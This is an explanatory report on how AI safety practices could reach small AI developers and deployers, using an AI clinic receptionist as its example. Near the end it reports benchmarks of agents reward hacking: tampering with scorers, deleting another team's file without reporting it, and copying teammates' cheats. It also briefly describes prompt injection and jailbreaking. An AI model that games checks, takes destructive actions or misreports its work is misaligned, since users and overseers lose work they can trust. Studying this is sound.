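# How safety practices could spread to small AI developers and deployers

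## Who the small developers and deployers are, and which practices they would need

AI safety practices are methods for finding out whether an AI system can do harm, and for limiting the harm once people are using it. Most of them come from the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Far more organisations use those models, and most of them are much smaller than the labs. Some are small developers, companies with few staff and no dedicated safety team that train AI models, fine-tune them (adjust them by further training) or build products on them. Others are deployers, which use an AI system with their own staff, customers or patients, whether or not they built it. For example, a dental clinic with a chatbot on its website is a deployer.

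Spreading a tested method to the many people who lack it is an old problem outside AI. Governments have sent advisers to farms for more than a century, and health researchers have run randomised trials on how to get small medical clinics to adopt better care. A practice can pass from one organisation to another through different channels, such as a written guide, a visiting adviser, a law or a safety feature built into a product. Which channel could work for a given practice depends on who can carry it out. With AI, this is less obvious than it sounds, because nobody between the lab and the user controls the whole system.

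### From the lab to the clinic

Emma is an AI receptionist that answers the telephone at family doctors' clinics in England. According to Landymore's *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (2026), QuantumLoopAI built it and a number of clinics in South Yorkshire use it. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), by the local patients' watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, describes how Emma and similar systems handle calls. The software picks up at once and asks why the patient is ringing. After the patient answers in their own words, the software works out what they need, asks some questions, usually including name, date of birth and address, and sends the clinic a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next. If the problem is medical, a doctor makes the clinical decision.

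Products of this sort generally run on a language model that some other company trained. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, sketch the usual arrangement with a customer-service chatbot: one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, an application developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge, and the user's own habits shape it further. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) reserves the term "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else developed. Such a developer may get the model straight from the lab or through a hosting company such as Microsoft Azure. (Which model Emma runs on makes no difference to what follows.)

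The lab knows the model best but sees the least of the clinic that uses it. It holds the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, and it can retrain the model or refuse to release it. It also sets rules that developers, deployers and users cannot switch off. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call this a "prompt stack": the lab's rules take priority over the written instructions that developers and deployers add, and those take priority over whatever the user types. For example, if a higher instruction forbids content about real public figures, the model should refuse a user's request for a homework essay about Taylor Swift. But the lab does not see when the clinic's software cannot make out the postcode of a caller in South Yorkshire.

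The builder writes the product's instructions, connects the phone lines and patient records, and decides what the software may do with them, but it cannot look inside the model it uses. A developer who trained a model in-house can probe it to find out why it gave a certain answer. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that a developer who depends on a supplier's model cannot do this in the same way, and has to build its own explanations on top of the supplier's. Neumann and colleagues note that most model suppliers also keep their standing instructions confidential and can change them at short notice.

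The clinic deals directly with callers, can read transcripts of their calls, and can change many of the system's settings. Quantumloop Technologies' *EMMA AI*, the builder's entry in a British government catalogue for public-sector buyers, lists call flows, languages, routing rules and the thresholds for passing a call to staff among the settings a clinic's manager can adjust. Healthwatch Doncaster found settings for how many times a patient must ask for a person before being put through, and for which words put a caller through immediately. Clinics can also keep a list of phone numbers that always ring through to a person.

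A system can produce a result nobody wanted even when each part behaves as intended. Neumann and Singh imagine a worker who tells their employer's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels this a crisis, and a language model writes the response meant for a crisis. The worker's moment of stress becomes a formal case on file, and no party saw more than its own part of the process.

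### The practices, on one phone line

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. For Emma, that might mean playing it two hundred recorded calls in local accents, including some that describe a heart attack indirectly, and counting how many of the urgent calls reach staff marked as urgent. Red-teaming is a less orderly process in which people deliberately try to make the system do something harmful. A red-teamer might call posing as a patient's former husband and try to get her new address, or repeatedly press the software to recommend a dose.

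Safeguards limit the harm that remains after testing. A filter blocks certain inputs or outputs, such as any reply that names a dose. Limited permissions restrict what the software can do. An AI receptionist that can file requests but can't cancel prescriptions will never cancel one by mistake, however badly it misunderstands the caller. Human approval requires a person to agree before anything happens, and Emma's design relies heavily on it. Quantumloop Technologies states that clinical decisions remain with qualified professionals. But staff can only approve what reaches them. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain whom the system repeatedly failed to understand. When she explained her symptoms, it told her to go to the emergency department, and she hung up.

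Safeguards also have drawbacks, which may affect some people more than others. If the software mishears the name of a medicine, a patient could get the wrong drug, so it may ask the caller to spell the name in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet. Healthwatch Doncaster accepts this reason but points out that most people cannot spell their own medication, almost nobody knows that alphabet, and callers with strong accents or names uncommon in English are asked most often.

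Monitoring means watching the system while people use it, through logs, automatic alerts and someone reading a sample of transcripts. Incident response is a plan for who will stop the system, who will tell the patients and who will find the cause when something goes wrong. Quantumloop Technologies says it grades incidents on a five-level scale, assesses critical ones within an hour, looks for the root cause and sends the clinic a report. If the service fails, calls go to the clinic's own reception lines. The company also has a clinical safety officer, which many small developers lack.

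### Tests that only the trainer can run, and tests that it cannot

Some practices make no sense for a clinic or for most builders. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped originate such policies. The companies most often test whether their models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has to strengthen its protections. Eleven commit to guarding model weights against theft, and eight give conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

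The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest labs, describes the procedure as a two-step if-then rule. The lab first checks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as giving expert-level biology help to someone planning an attack. If it does, the lab adds safeguards and then assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further.

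These tests belong to the trainer mainly because of access and timing. They have to start before release, ideally on a version without the usual protections, since refusals may hide what the model can do. A bad result also calls for responses that only the trainer can make. A clinic that found its AI receptionist could explain the chemistry of nerve agents could switch it off and complain to the supplier, but the model would still be available elsewhere. Outside researchers do test released models, though, and a small developer that trains its own model or downloads the weights of an open one takes on some of the trainer's jobs.

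The lab cannot run some other tests. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman recovering from a stroke who could not make Emma, a clinic's AI receptionist, understand her. Her speech was fragmented, and the service asked her not to use the speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the handset with only one hand. After several attempts she registered with another clinic, and the one she left has since withdrawn the system. A general test of a language model is very unlikely to have found that combination of problems, but a few trial calls by patients with speech difficulties might have.

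The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England, similarly divides safety work between developers and adopters. It tells clinics that one safety standard applies to a product's developer and another to the organisation that adopts it, and that both must carry out a risk assessment. The clinic must also keep a hazard log and appoint a senior clinician trained in digital safety. NHS North East London (2026), a regional health body, likewise tells each clinic considering an AI receptionist to do the required safety assurance itself.

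However, Neumann and Singh argue that a test in the actual setting can show that something went wrong without showing why. The clinic may learn that the system fails on postcodes, but it usually cannot tell whether the fault lies in the speech recognition, the model or the builder's instructions. The finding is therefore of little use unless the clinic passes it back up the chain to someone who can identify the cause.

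### Why a useful practice may fail to spread

Healthwatch Doncaster describes in some detail four clinics that tried AI receptionists. One put a lot of work into its receptionist and is doing well with it. A clinic in Barnsley has used one the longest. Staff morale there "went through the floor" at the start, but the manager says she would do it again. The other two clinics turned theirs off. The technology was much the same, so something about the clinics, or what they knew, must have differed.

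Sometimes a practice doesn't spread because nobody has heard of it. Developers are probably more aware than they used to be of concerns such as fairness, transparency and privacy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies of how companies handle such concerns, found that many developers in studies from 2019 to 2022 had not recognised them as relevant to their work, while participants in later studies mostly had. More than half of the studies recruited in the United States or Britain, so this may not hold elsewhere. But people may still not know that a particular measure exists. Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no patients knew of the bypass list, and that most clinics had never checked what happens to a caller who has no smartphone or internet. The Barnsley manager wished she could have talked to clinics already using such a system, but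 "there was nowhere to do that".

Other organisations know what they should do but have nobody to do it. More than 120 of the papers in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* report that even the people in charge of such work often lack the expertise for it. In a 2023 study covered by the review, Balayn and colleagues found practitioners running every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. The problem is worse at start-ups than at large companies, because the pressure to survive leaves them little capacity for anything else. At a clinic, someone has to read what the software produces, spot the errors, ask for changes and check that they worked, which Healthwatch Doncaster says is realistically a full-time job. One of the clinics that gave up on the system had bought it because it could not keep its receptionists.

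A third barrier is that the organisation gains too little from safety practices, because others bear the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this as a game in which a model supplier chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm chooses its own additional safety investment and how much to produce. The paper assumes that the supplier is not liable for accidents and loses no reputation over them. The supplier can therefore recover its safety spending only through the fees, and firms will pay for safety only as far as it lowers their own costs. Harm that costs no firm anything doesn't affect how much the supplier invests. The assumption about reputation seems reasonable for a lab several steps away from the patient, but less so for the builder, since the BBC and the *Guardian* reported Emma's trouble with Yorkshire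 accents. Clinics also bear some of the harm, as when angry patients shouted at receptionists, but the complaints figures don't include patients who quietly leave.

The remaining barrier is that people cannot see whether a practice works. Quantumloop Technologies advertise that Emma answers every call, with "zero missed patient contact". Healthwatch Doncaster write of the woman in pain who hung up: "As far as the reports are concerned, that call was answered." The builder's dashboard can show the number of abandoned calls, but the watchdog found that almost nobody counts the people who gave up. Builders also struggle to tell whether their own safeguards work. Their cheapest safeguard is a written instruction to the model, and a review of 287 papers on such instructions by Neumann and colleagues found contradictory claims about what they achieve. A builder can write "never give medical advice"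 and still not know how often the model will give it. If the harm is rare, the builder will see none in most months, whether or not the safeguard works.

### How to read the trials

Healthwatch Doncaster reports that the clinics that did well with AI receptionists were the ones that assigned someone to check the output. The checking may have made the difference, or clinics that can spare a person may be better run in general and would have done well anyway. Interviews and complaints cannot show which explanation is right.

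In a randomised trial, researchers recruit, say, forty clinics and use a lottery to decide which get help and which carry on as before, so that at the start the two groups differ only by luck. A trial that assigns whole groups of people, such as clinics or villages, is called cluster-randomised. Patients of one clinic tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and *ρ* is the share of all variation that lies between clinics. With 20 clinics, 100 patients in each and *ρ* = 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 unrelated patients.

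A stepped-wedge trial gives every clinic the help eventually and uses a lottery to set the order. Five clinics might start in January, five more in March, and so on, with those still waiting serving as the comparison. Organisations like the design because no clinic misses out. But researchers have to separate the effect of the help from everything else that changed over the same months, which could be a lot with AI. If the supplier swaps the model in April, calls change at every clinic at once, including those still waiting for help.

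Suppose that 20% of clinics without help test their system every month, and 30% of those with help do. The difference is 10 percentage points, but it can also be reported as a 50% increase, which sounds larger. Many trials report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, which here gives 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 without help and 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 with it. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, about 1.7, and a value of 1 means no difference. Trials usually give a 95% confidence interval around the estimate, and if that range includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages. A rise from 2% to 3%, for example, gives an odds ratio of 1.52 and a ratio of percentages of 1.5. For common events, the odds ratio can mislead badly. A rise from 60%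 to 80% gives an odds ratio of 2.67, though only a third more clinics are running the tests.

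## How far safety practices reach small organisations now

Nobody has counted how many small organisations test their AI systems or monitor them in use. Researchers have collected published documents, interviewed developers and surveyed business owners, but much of this work covers companies far larger than a family doctors' clinic, or practices such a clinic doesn't need. It still gives some idea of where safety practices stop spreading, and why.

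### What the makers of AI agents publish

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing websites or changing customer records. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the public information available at the end of 2025 about 30 prominent agents. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its release date, the model behind it, when it asks a person for approval and whether an outside party has tested it. They read websites, documentation and papers and tried some demos, but ran no safety tests. A second annotator checked every entry. "None found" means they found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that the item does not exist.

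They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The share was much higher for safety, at 135 of 240 fields (56%), with eight safety fields for each of the 30 agents. For 25 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents, all from frontier labs, had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

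The distinction between agent and model matters because some failures appear only once a model can act. For example, a browser agent may obey an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page. Security researchers had documented such weaknesses in two of the five browser agents.

The gaps were largest, at 66%, for the 13 products that businesses use to automate their own work. A small firm might use one of these products to build an agent. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, lets a business make one by filling in templates. HubSpot lists security certifications and mentions that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but doesn't give the method or the results. Customers are responsible for most of the guardrails on the agents they build, so a five-person estate agency would have to decide for itself what its agent may do without approval.

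Staufer and colleagues chose prominent products, which limits what we can learn from their work about small developers. An agent qualified if it drew at least 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on GitHub, for open-source projects), if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if the developer belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies. It also had to be general-purpose, which rules out an AI receptionist like Emma. A small builder might test carefully for its one client and publish nothing, since writing a public safety report takes work and mostly helps outsiders. So the fact that billion-dollar companies disclose little doesn't show that small ones have worse safety practices.

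The other limit is that they measured disclosure. A company may test a lot in private and publish nothing, or hardly test at all despite having an impressive safety framework on its website. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The other entries may have been right, or the developers may not have dealt with the email. Disclosure still matters to small buyers, because a clinic comparing two products can't take account of a test it can't find out about.

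### What developers report doing

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the review of 161 studies, gives a better view of what happens inside companies. It describes a change in who does responsible AI work, as well as the rise in awareness. In the earlier studies, the work mostly fell to individual employees who happened to care, and some developers found bias in their models by accident. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, routine tests for bias and, at some companies, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets. Many of these comparisons are between different samples, but the researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

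A company needs enough employees for one of them to specialise, so these improvements are probably weak evidence about the smallest firms. More than 120 of the papers report that even larger companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing products. The people responsible have to fit their tests into schedules set by product teams, and managers tend to spend their hiring budgets on product development. Start-ups usually lack the dedicated teams that large technology companies have, although Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that start-up staff understood why they should check their models for bias. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* cites only six studies for the comparison between start-ups and large companies. It seems believable that start-ups lag behind, but these studies don't show how large the gap is.

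The studies also concentrate on certain harms. The tasks they cover most are testing for fairness, making models explainable (so that people can understand why a model gave a certain answer) and writing documentation. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI that predict or classify, and few deal specifically with generative AI. A developer who can check whether a loan model turns down too many women may not know how to test whether an agent will send one customer's file to another. None of the three tasks would reveal whether a model could help with a cyberattack either. The findings about limited time and staff probably apply to such severe harms too, since a shortage of testers affects every kind of testing, but the findings about skills and tools may not.

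Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people who build on models that others have trained, so their paper, *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, is more relevant to small developers. They interviewed 18 developers, five of whom worked at small organisations and three on open-source projects. They then surveyed 86 developers from a paid online panel and compared the answers with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

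The survey respondents said they cared about safety. They rated the importance of eight concerns, such as private data leaking from the model, on a five-point scale, and the averages ranged from 4.21 to 4.56. They rated their practices on a four-point scale, from "I don't do this at all" to "I prioritise this as a critical task", and the averages ranged from 2.86 to 3.25. If both are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the concerns score between 80 and 89 and the practices between 62 and 75. The gap isn't huge, and the two scales don't measure quite the same thing, since respondents can call a problem extremely important without doing anything about it.

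The true gap may be wider, because Gao and colleagues kept the survey short by asking only about practices that at least half of the 18 interviewees had mentioned. That left out filtering inputs and outputs (mentioned by seven), monitoring them (also seven), and looking into the supplier's model before using it (five). Some interviewees may do these things without having thought to mention them, but the survey has no scores for these practices, which include two of the most basic safeguards.

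Even practices that most developers report can differ a lot in quality. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees said they test their models for safety. One picked questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe, and another combined automated scores with human review of the worst cases. Eight relied on the companies behind the models to have taken care of safety. One company requires staff to encrypt datasets before moving them, while a developer on a small team described a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data stay in the office.

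Gao and colleagues also think developers pay too little attention to misuse by ordinary users. Irresponsible or unintended use, such as a manager dismissing employees on an AI system's recommendation alone, was involved in 31% of the incidents, but the developers surveyed gave it the lowest importance score. The evidence is fairly weak, because that score was still 4.21 out of 5 and these developers did not necessarily build the systems in the database. The findings are also hard to apply to small organisations, because Gao and colleagues contacted members of larger organisations first and did not report the survey answers by company size.

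### What small firms tell surveyors

Surveys of ordinary businesses reach many more small deployers, but their questions are vaguer. The best sample is in the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, including 1,154 with fewer than ten employees. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks from using AI. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

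This does not mean that three-quarters of British businesses use AI without safeguards, because the group includes firms that were only considering AI and had nothing yet to protect. The question was also about cyber security, so a clinic might answer no even if it reads its AI receptionist's transcripts every evening. Another might answer yes when all it does is forbid staff to paste patient records into a chatbot.

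The answers about ordinary cyber security are more informative, because they show how much depends on size.

| Share of UK businesses that | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained staff in cyber security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| have a formal cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| formally reviewed risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
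| have an external cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

Cyber security is a much older concern than AI safety, and 42% of micro businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year. Yet only one in seven trains its staff, so probably not many more have a routine for testing a chatbot. The third row matters most for AI because small deployers depend heavily on their suppliers.

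The Australian government's National AI Centre asks businesses about safeguards more directly, in a monthly survey it commissions from the research company Fifth Quadrant. Leaver (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reports that 43% of small and medium-sized businesses used AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of these users checked the AI's outputs before they affected customers. Far fewer told customers that they used AI or had a formal way for customers to raise concerns. According to the National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption*, the survey collects 400 responses a month from research panels and weights them by industry, location and size. Three months would give about 1,200 responses and roughly 500 AI users, which is enough to trust "about half" as a rough figure. But Leaver gives a single figure for all businesses with between zero and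 500 employees. "Checking" could also mean anything from reading every email before it goes out to glancing at a few.

Companies that sell to small businesses pay for many of the other surveys. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey from the third quarter of 2026 by Pax8, an online marketplace that sells AI and cloud software through IT providers. Among small businesses already engaged with AI, 67% had built at least one AI tool that was in regular use, and 46% were building or testing agents. The headline is based on the 36% that had a formal review, but another 41% said they consistently review their tools without documenting it, so more than three-quarters reported some kind of review. The article also applies the 36% to "the 81% of businesses using their AI solutions", but 81% is its figure for the United States alone, so it is unclear which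 firms the 36% describes. Pax8 says an earlier wave, in March 2026, sampled 400 business leaders at American companies with 5 to 499 employees. Pax8 gains if small firms conclude that they need outside help, which its reports recommend.

Two other figures measure general AI readiness and preparedness for attacks rather than safety practices. *AI for SMBs* (2026), a study by the market research firm IDC for the software company SAS, puts 36.6% of small and medium-sized businesses in the lowest of four stages of readiness, where "governance is absent". The stages also cover strategy and how a company chooses its uses of AI. *Navigating the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 84% of micro businesses are unprepared for AI-related threats or taking only early steps. These threats are mainly attacks that AI makes faster and more convincing, which a firm can face without using any AI itself. Sage, which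 sells accounting software, sponsored the research, which sampled 2,210 firms worldwide, according to Alsop's *Cyber security climbs the SMB agenda, as AI pressure exposes resilience gaps* (2026).

### Which barrier stands out

The four barriers are not knowing about a practice, having nobody to do it, gaining too little from it and being unable to see whether it works. The evidence is clearest for the second, the lack of people, skills and time, and it comes from quite different kinds of research. The interview studies report this lack at companies of all sizes, and more strongly at start-ups. DSIT found that the person most responsible for cyber security in micro businesses was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. That person worked specifically in IT in only 3% of cases. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* surveyed more than 2,000 smaller firms in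 12 countries and found that time constraints, maintenance costs and skills gaps made it harder for firms to use digital tools well. The sample isn't representative, but nothing suggests that a better one would reverse this finding. In another Pax8 survey, reported by Channel Dive, nearly a quarter of the American firms named a lack of internal expertise as their main barrier to adopting AI at all.

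The survey by Gao and colleagues is weak evidence of which challenges are biggest, because respondents agreed with nearly all of them. Ten of the eleven challenges averaged 4 or more out of 5. Lack of staff and poor documentation tied for the highest average, at 4.26.

Surveys may also exaggerate this barrier, because it is easier to tell an interviewer that you had no time than that you didn't think the work was worth doing. A start-up that hires three engineers to build features and nobody to test them has chosen to put features ahead of testing, even if it experiences the result as a staff shortage. A lack of time or staff is a more convincing explanation from a hairdresser with two employees, who could not hire a specialist anyway.

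Evidence on incentives is therefore mostly indirect. The Australian pattern fits the idea that firms guard against harm to themselves. Half of the AI users check outputs, which helps them avoid the embarrassment of sending a customer a bad answer, whereas a complaints procedure mainly helps the customer. But firms may check outputs simply because it is the more obvious thing to do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* offers more direct evidence. In several of the studies it covers, employees met resistance from their managers when safety work would cost money or delay a launch.

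Awareness seems to be a smaller problem for developers than for deployers. Developers mostly recognise the risks when asked about them. Deployers may not even know which AI systems they have and need to safeguard. In the survey that Mousicos describes, 35% of firms had discovered unapproved AI running in the business within the past six months. Not many small firms seem to be asking for safety guidance either. When National Australia Bank asked smaller businesses what would help them with AI, 13% wanted a clear checklist of do's and don'ts and 7% wanted guidance from a bank, accountant or other trusted adviser, according to NAB's *Beyond the Hype* (2026).

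In Gao and colleagues' survey, 85% of the developers agreed that the lack of good benchmarks and monitoring systems, which could show whether a practice works, is a problem. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Fifth Quadrant's *AI Governance*, a study of Australian organisations, found that many had a committee and a strategy but few safeguards that operate once a system is in use. About a third planned to start monitoring for drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance. Firms with a committee are unlikely to be among the smallest, and micro businesses are probably no further ahead.

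### What nobody has measured

None of these surveys included questions about whether a small business had ever run a safety evaluation, how many cases it tried or what it changed as a result, and no one checked the answers against records. Self-reports can be unreliable even on simple matters. In the British survey, 22% of businesses did not know whether they had any insurance against cyber attacks, even though Ipsos spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security. People are unlikely to be more reliable about something as vague as "reviewing" an AI tool. Fidelity, or how closely a firm's practice matches the version that was shown to work, is therefore unknown.

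Safety practices are hardest to measure in the smallest firms. Pax8's March survey of American companies left out those with fewer than five employees. The Australian survey includes them, but its published figure for output checks groups them with firms a hundred times their size. DSIT's survey covers more than a thousand micro businesses and could provide the most information about them if Ipsos asked about harmful outputs as well as cyber security.

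Even less is known about small developers, although one developer's mistake can reach every clinic that buys its product. A general business survey will include few of them, and Gao and colleagues interviewed only five people from small organisations. Nobody appears to have drawn a representative sample of small companies that sell AI products. Data on the permissions these companies give their agents would be especially useful, because an agent that can delete records needs different safeguards from one that drafts emails.

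The surveys also cover only a firm's own practices. A two-person business whose chatbot supplier blocks dangerous replies could truthfully report that it has no safeguards, but be better protected than a competitor whose staff haven't read its written AI policy.

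## Safeguards that come with the model or platform

An inherited safeguard is one that a product gets from its model or platform supplier, without extra work by the organisation offering the product. Inheriting safeguards takes less of a small organisation's scarce staff time than any other way of adopting safety practices. However, the supplier doesn't know the risks specific to each product.

### How the safeguards reach a product

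Suppliers start building in safeguards when they train the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers collect examples of good behaviour, including refusals to explain how to make a bomb, and train the model to imitate them. People, or another AI system using written principles, then compare the model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the preferred ones. These safeguards are part of the model's weights, so every product built on the model gets them. They aren't fully reliable, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply if someone rephrases it or splits it into innocent-looking steps, which is called jailbreaking.

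Some suppliers add filters to the models they offer. On its Azure hosting service, Microsoft checks prompts and replies for content such as hate, violence and sexual material, with the threshold set to medium severity unless the customer changes it. Its default protections cover every OpenAI model it hosts except Whisper, which turns speech into text. These protections include a check for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips in text that the model wrongly treats as instructions.

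Suppliers also watch for misuse. Microsoft looks for content and behaviour suggesting that a customer is breaking its terms, as does Anthropic's Safeguards Team. A supplier may notice a pattern across thousands of accounts that no single customer could see.

The terms of use can require safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses for everyone and sets extra requirements for high-risk uses. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, these requirements include human oversight and telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and high-risk uses include legal, financial and employment-related ones. An older Anthropic announcement, *Updating our usage policy*, also counted products that affect healthcare decisions as high-risk.

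Default settings can also act as safeguards. HubSpot's Breeze, a template-based agent builder, requires a person to approve an agent's actions unless the customer chooses otherwise, according to Staufer and colleagues' index of prominent agents. Defaults probably matter more to small firms than to large ones, because a small firm may never check the settings.

This channel can also reach far more products at once than an adviser could by visiting businesses. Almost all the agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If one of those three suppliers makes its models better at resisting prompt injection, businesses that use them benefit even if they have never heard of prompt injection.

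### What an AI receptionist would inherit

If an AI receptionist like Emma runs on one of these models, it will very probably refuse to tell a caller how to make a nerve agent, without the builder or the clinic having to do anything. This is a real benefit, but few people calling a family doctor would ask such a question.

A more likely problem is advice that is fine for most people but wrong for the caller, such as suggesting ibuprofen to someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen risky. A filter for violence or self-harm isn't designed to catch this. The supplier could train its model to be more careful about medicines in general, but only the builder can decide that the receptionist should never discuss them.

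The supplier can't settle which records the model can access either. An AI receptionist that books appointments needs the clinic's calendar and perhaps the caller's date of birth. If the builder connects it to complete medical histories because that was easier, the model can access all of them. In the consumer products that Staufer and colleagues examined, suppliers often limit what the agent can do. Platforms for building agents mostly leave this to the customer.

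The model also can't connect users to a person, which takes a phone line and someone to answer it. Platforms often lack even simpler controls. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent for four of the 30 products, including HubSpot Breeze. For 21, they found no documentation that the product tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Platforms for businesses generally leave that disclosure to the business using them.

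A supplier's terms might fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's high-risk requirements apply only where the model's output reaches consumers, so they seem to cover an AI receptionist that discusses symptoms with patients. They might not cover a tool that summarises the same calls for a doctor, although a summary that leaves out a patient's chest pain could do as much harm. A supplier that sees only the text passing through its model also can't easily tell whether anyone at the clinic reads the requests. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety a shared responsibility and warns that the company's own features "are not failsafe".

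### How much depends on the choice of model

Since a product inherits its model's behaviour, choosing the model is itself a safety decision. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that makes the choice easier to examine. One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole so that a task looks finished when the agent hasn't done what the user wanted. Gray Swan calls this cheating. It gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these results:

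| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The supplier's name alone is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as the best of Google's Gemini 4 models, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. A builder who picked a model a year ago and hasn't changed it may be using a much worse one than the supplier's latest results suggest.

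The tasks are meant to be ordinary and are spread over 11 simulated environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one task, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An agent cleaning up a small firm's customer records could likewise delete ones the firm still needs.

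But 62.8% isn't the chance that a product built on Gemini 3.8 Flash will cheat on a given day. The benchmark uses tasks in which cheating is possible, and an AI receptionist that can only file requests has few loopholes to exploit. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model understands a Barnsley accent or gives good advice about medicines. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents a builder from easily checking how closely they resemble its own product's tasks.

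The differences between the top few models are too small to guide a builder's choice. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which suggests roughly 125 runs per model, so 0.8% would be about one run. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be luck.

The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheated less. For an AI receptionist that talks to strangers, prompt injection may be the more important test. Cheating is also a small part of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from programmer communities. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking,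 17.2% as destructive actions and 43.4% as overeagerness. Nobody verified the reports, and the categories don't exactly match Gray Swan's, since the deleted file would probably count as destructive too.

A model that behaves well alone may not behave well alongside other agents, which matters to firms that run several agents together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected.

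Telling a cheaper model not to cheat may reduce cheating, but it doesn't work for every model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested such instructions with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without an instruction and 8.5% of the time with a strict one that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and for four models an instruction made cheating more common. The numbers may not carry over to appointment booking, which is very different from hacking exercises. I still expect a better model to be the safer starting point, with the instruction added on top.

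### Open-weight models

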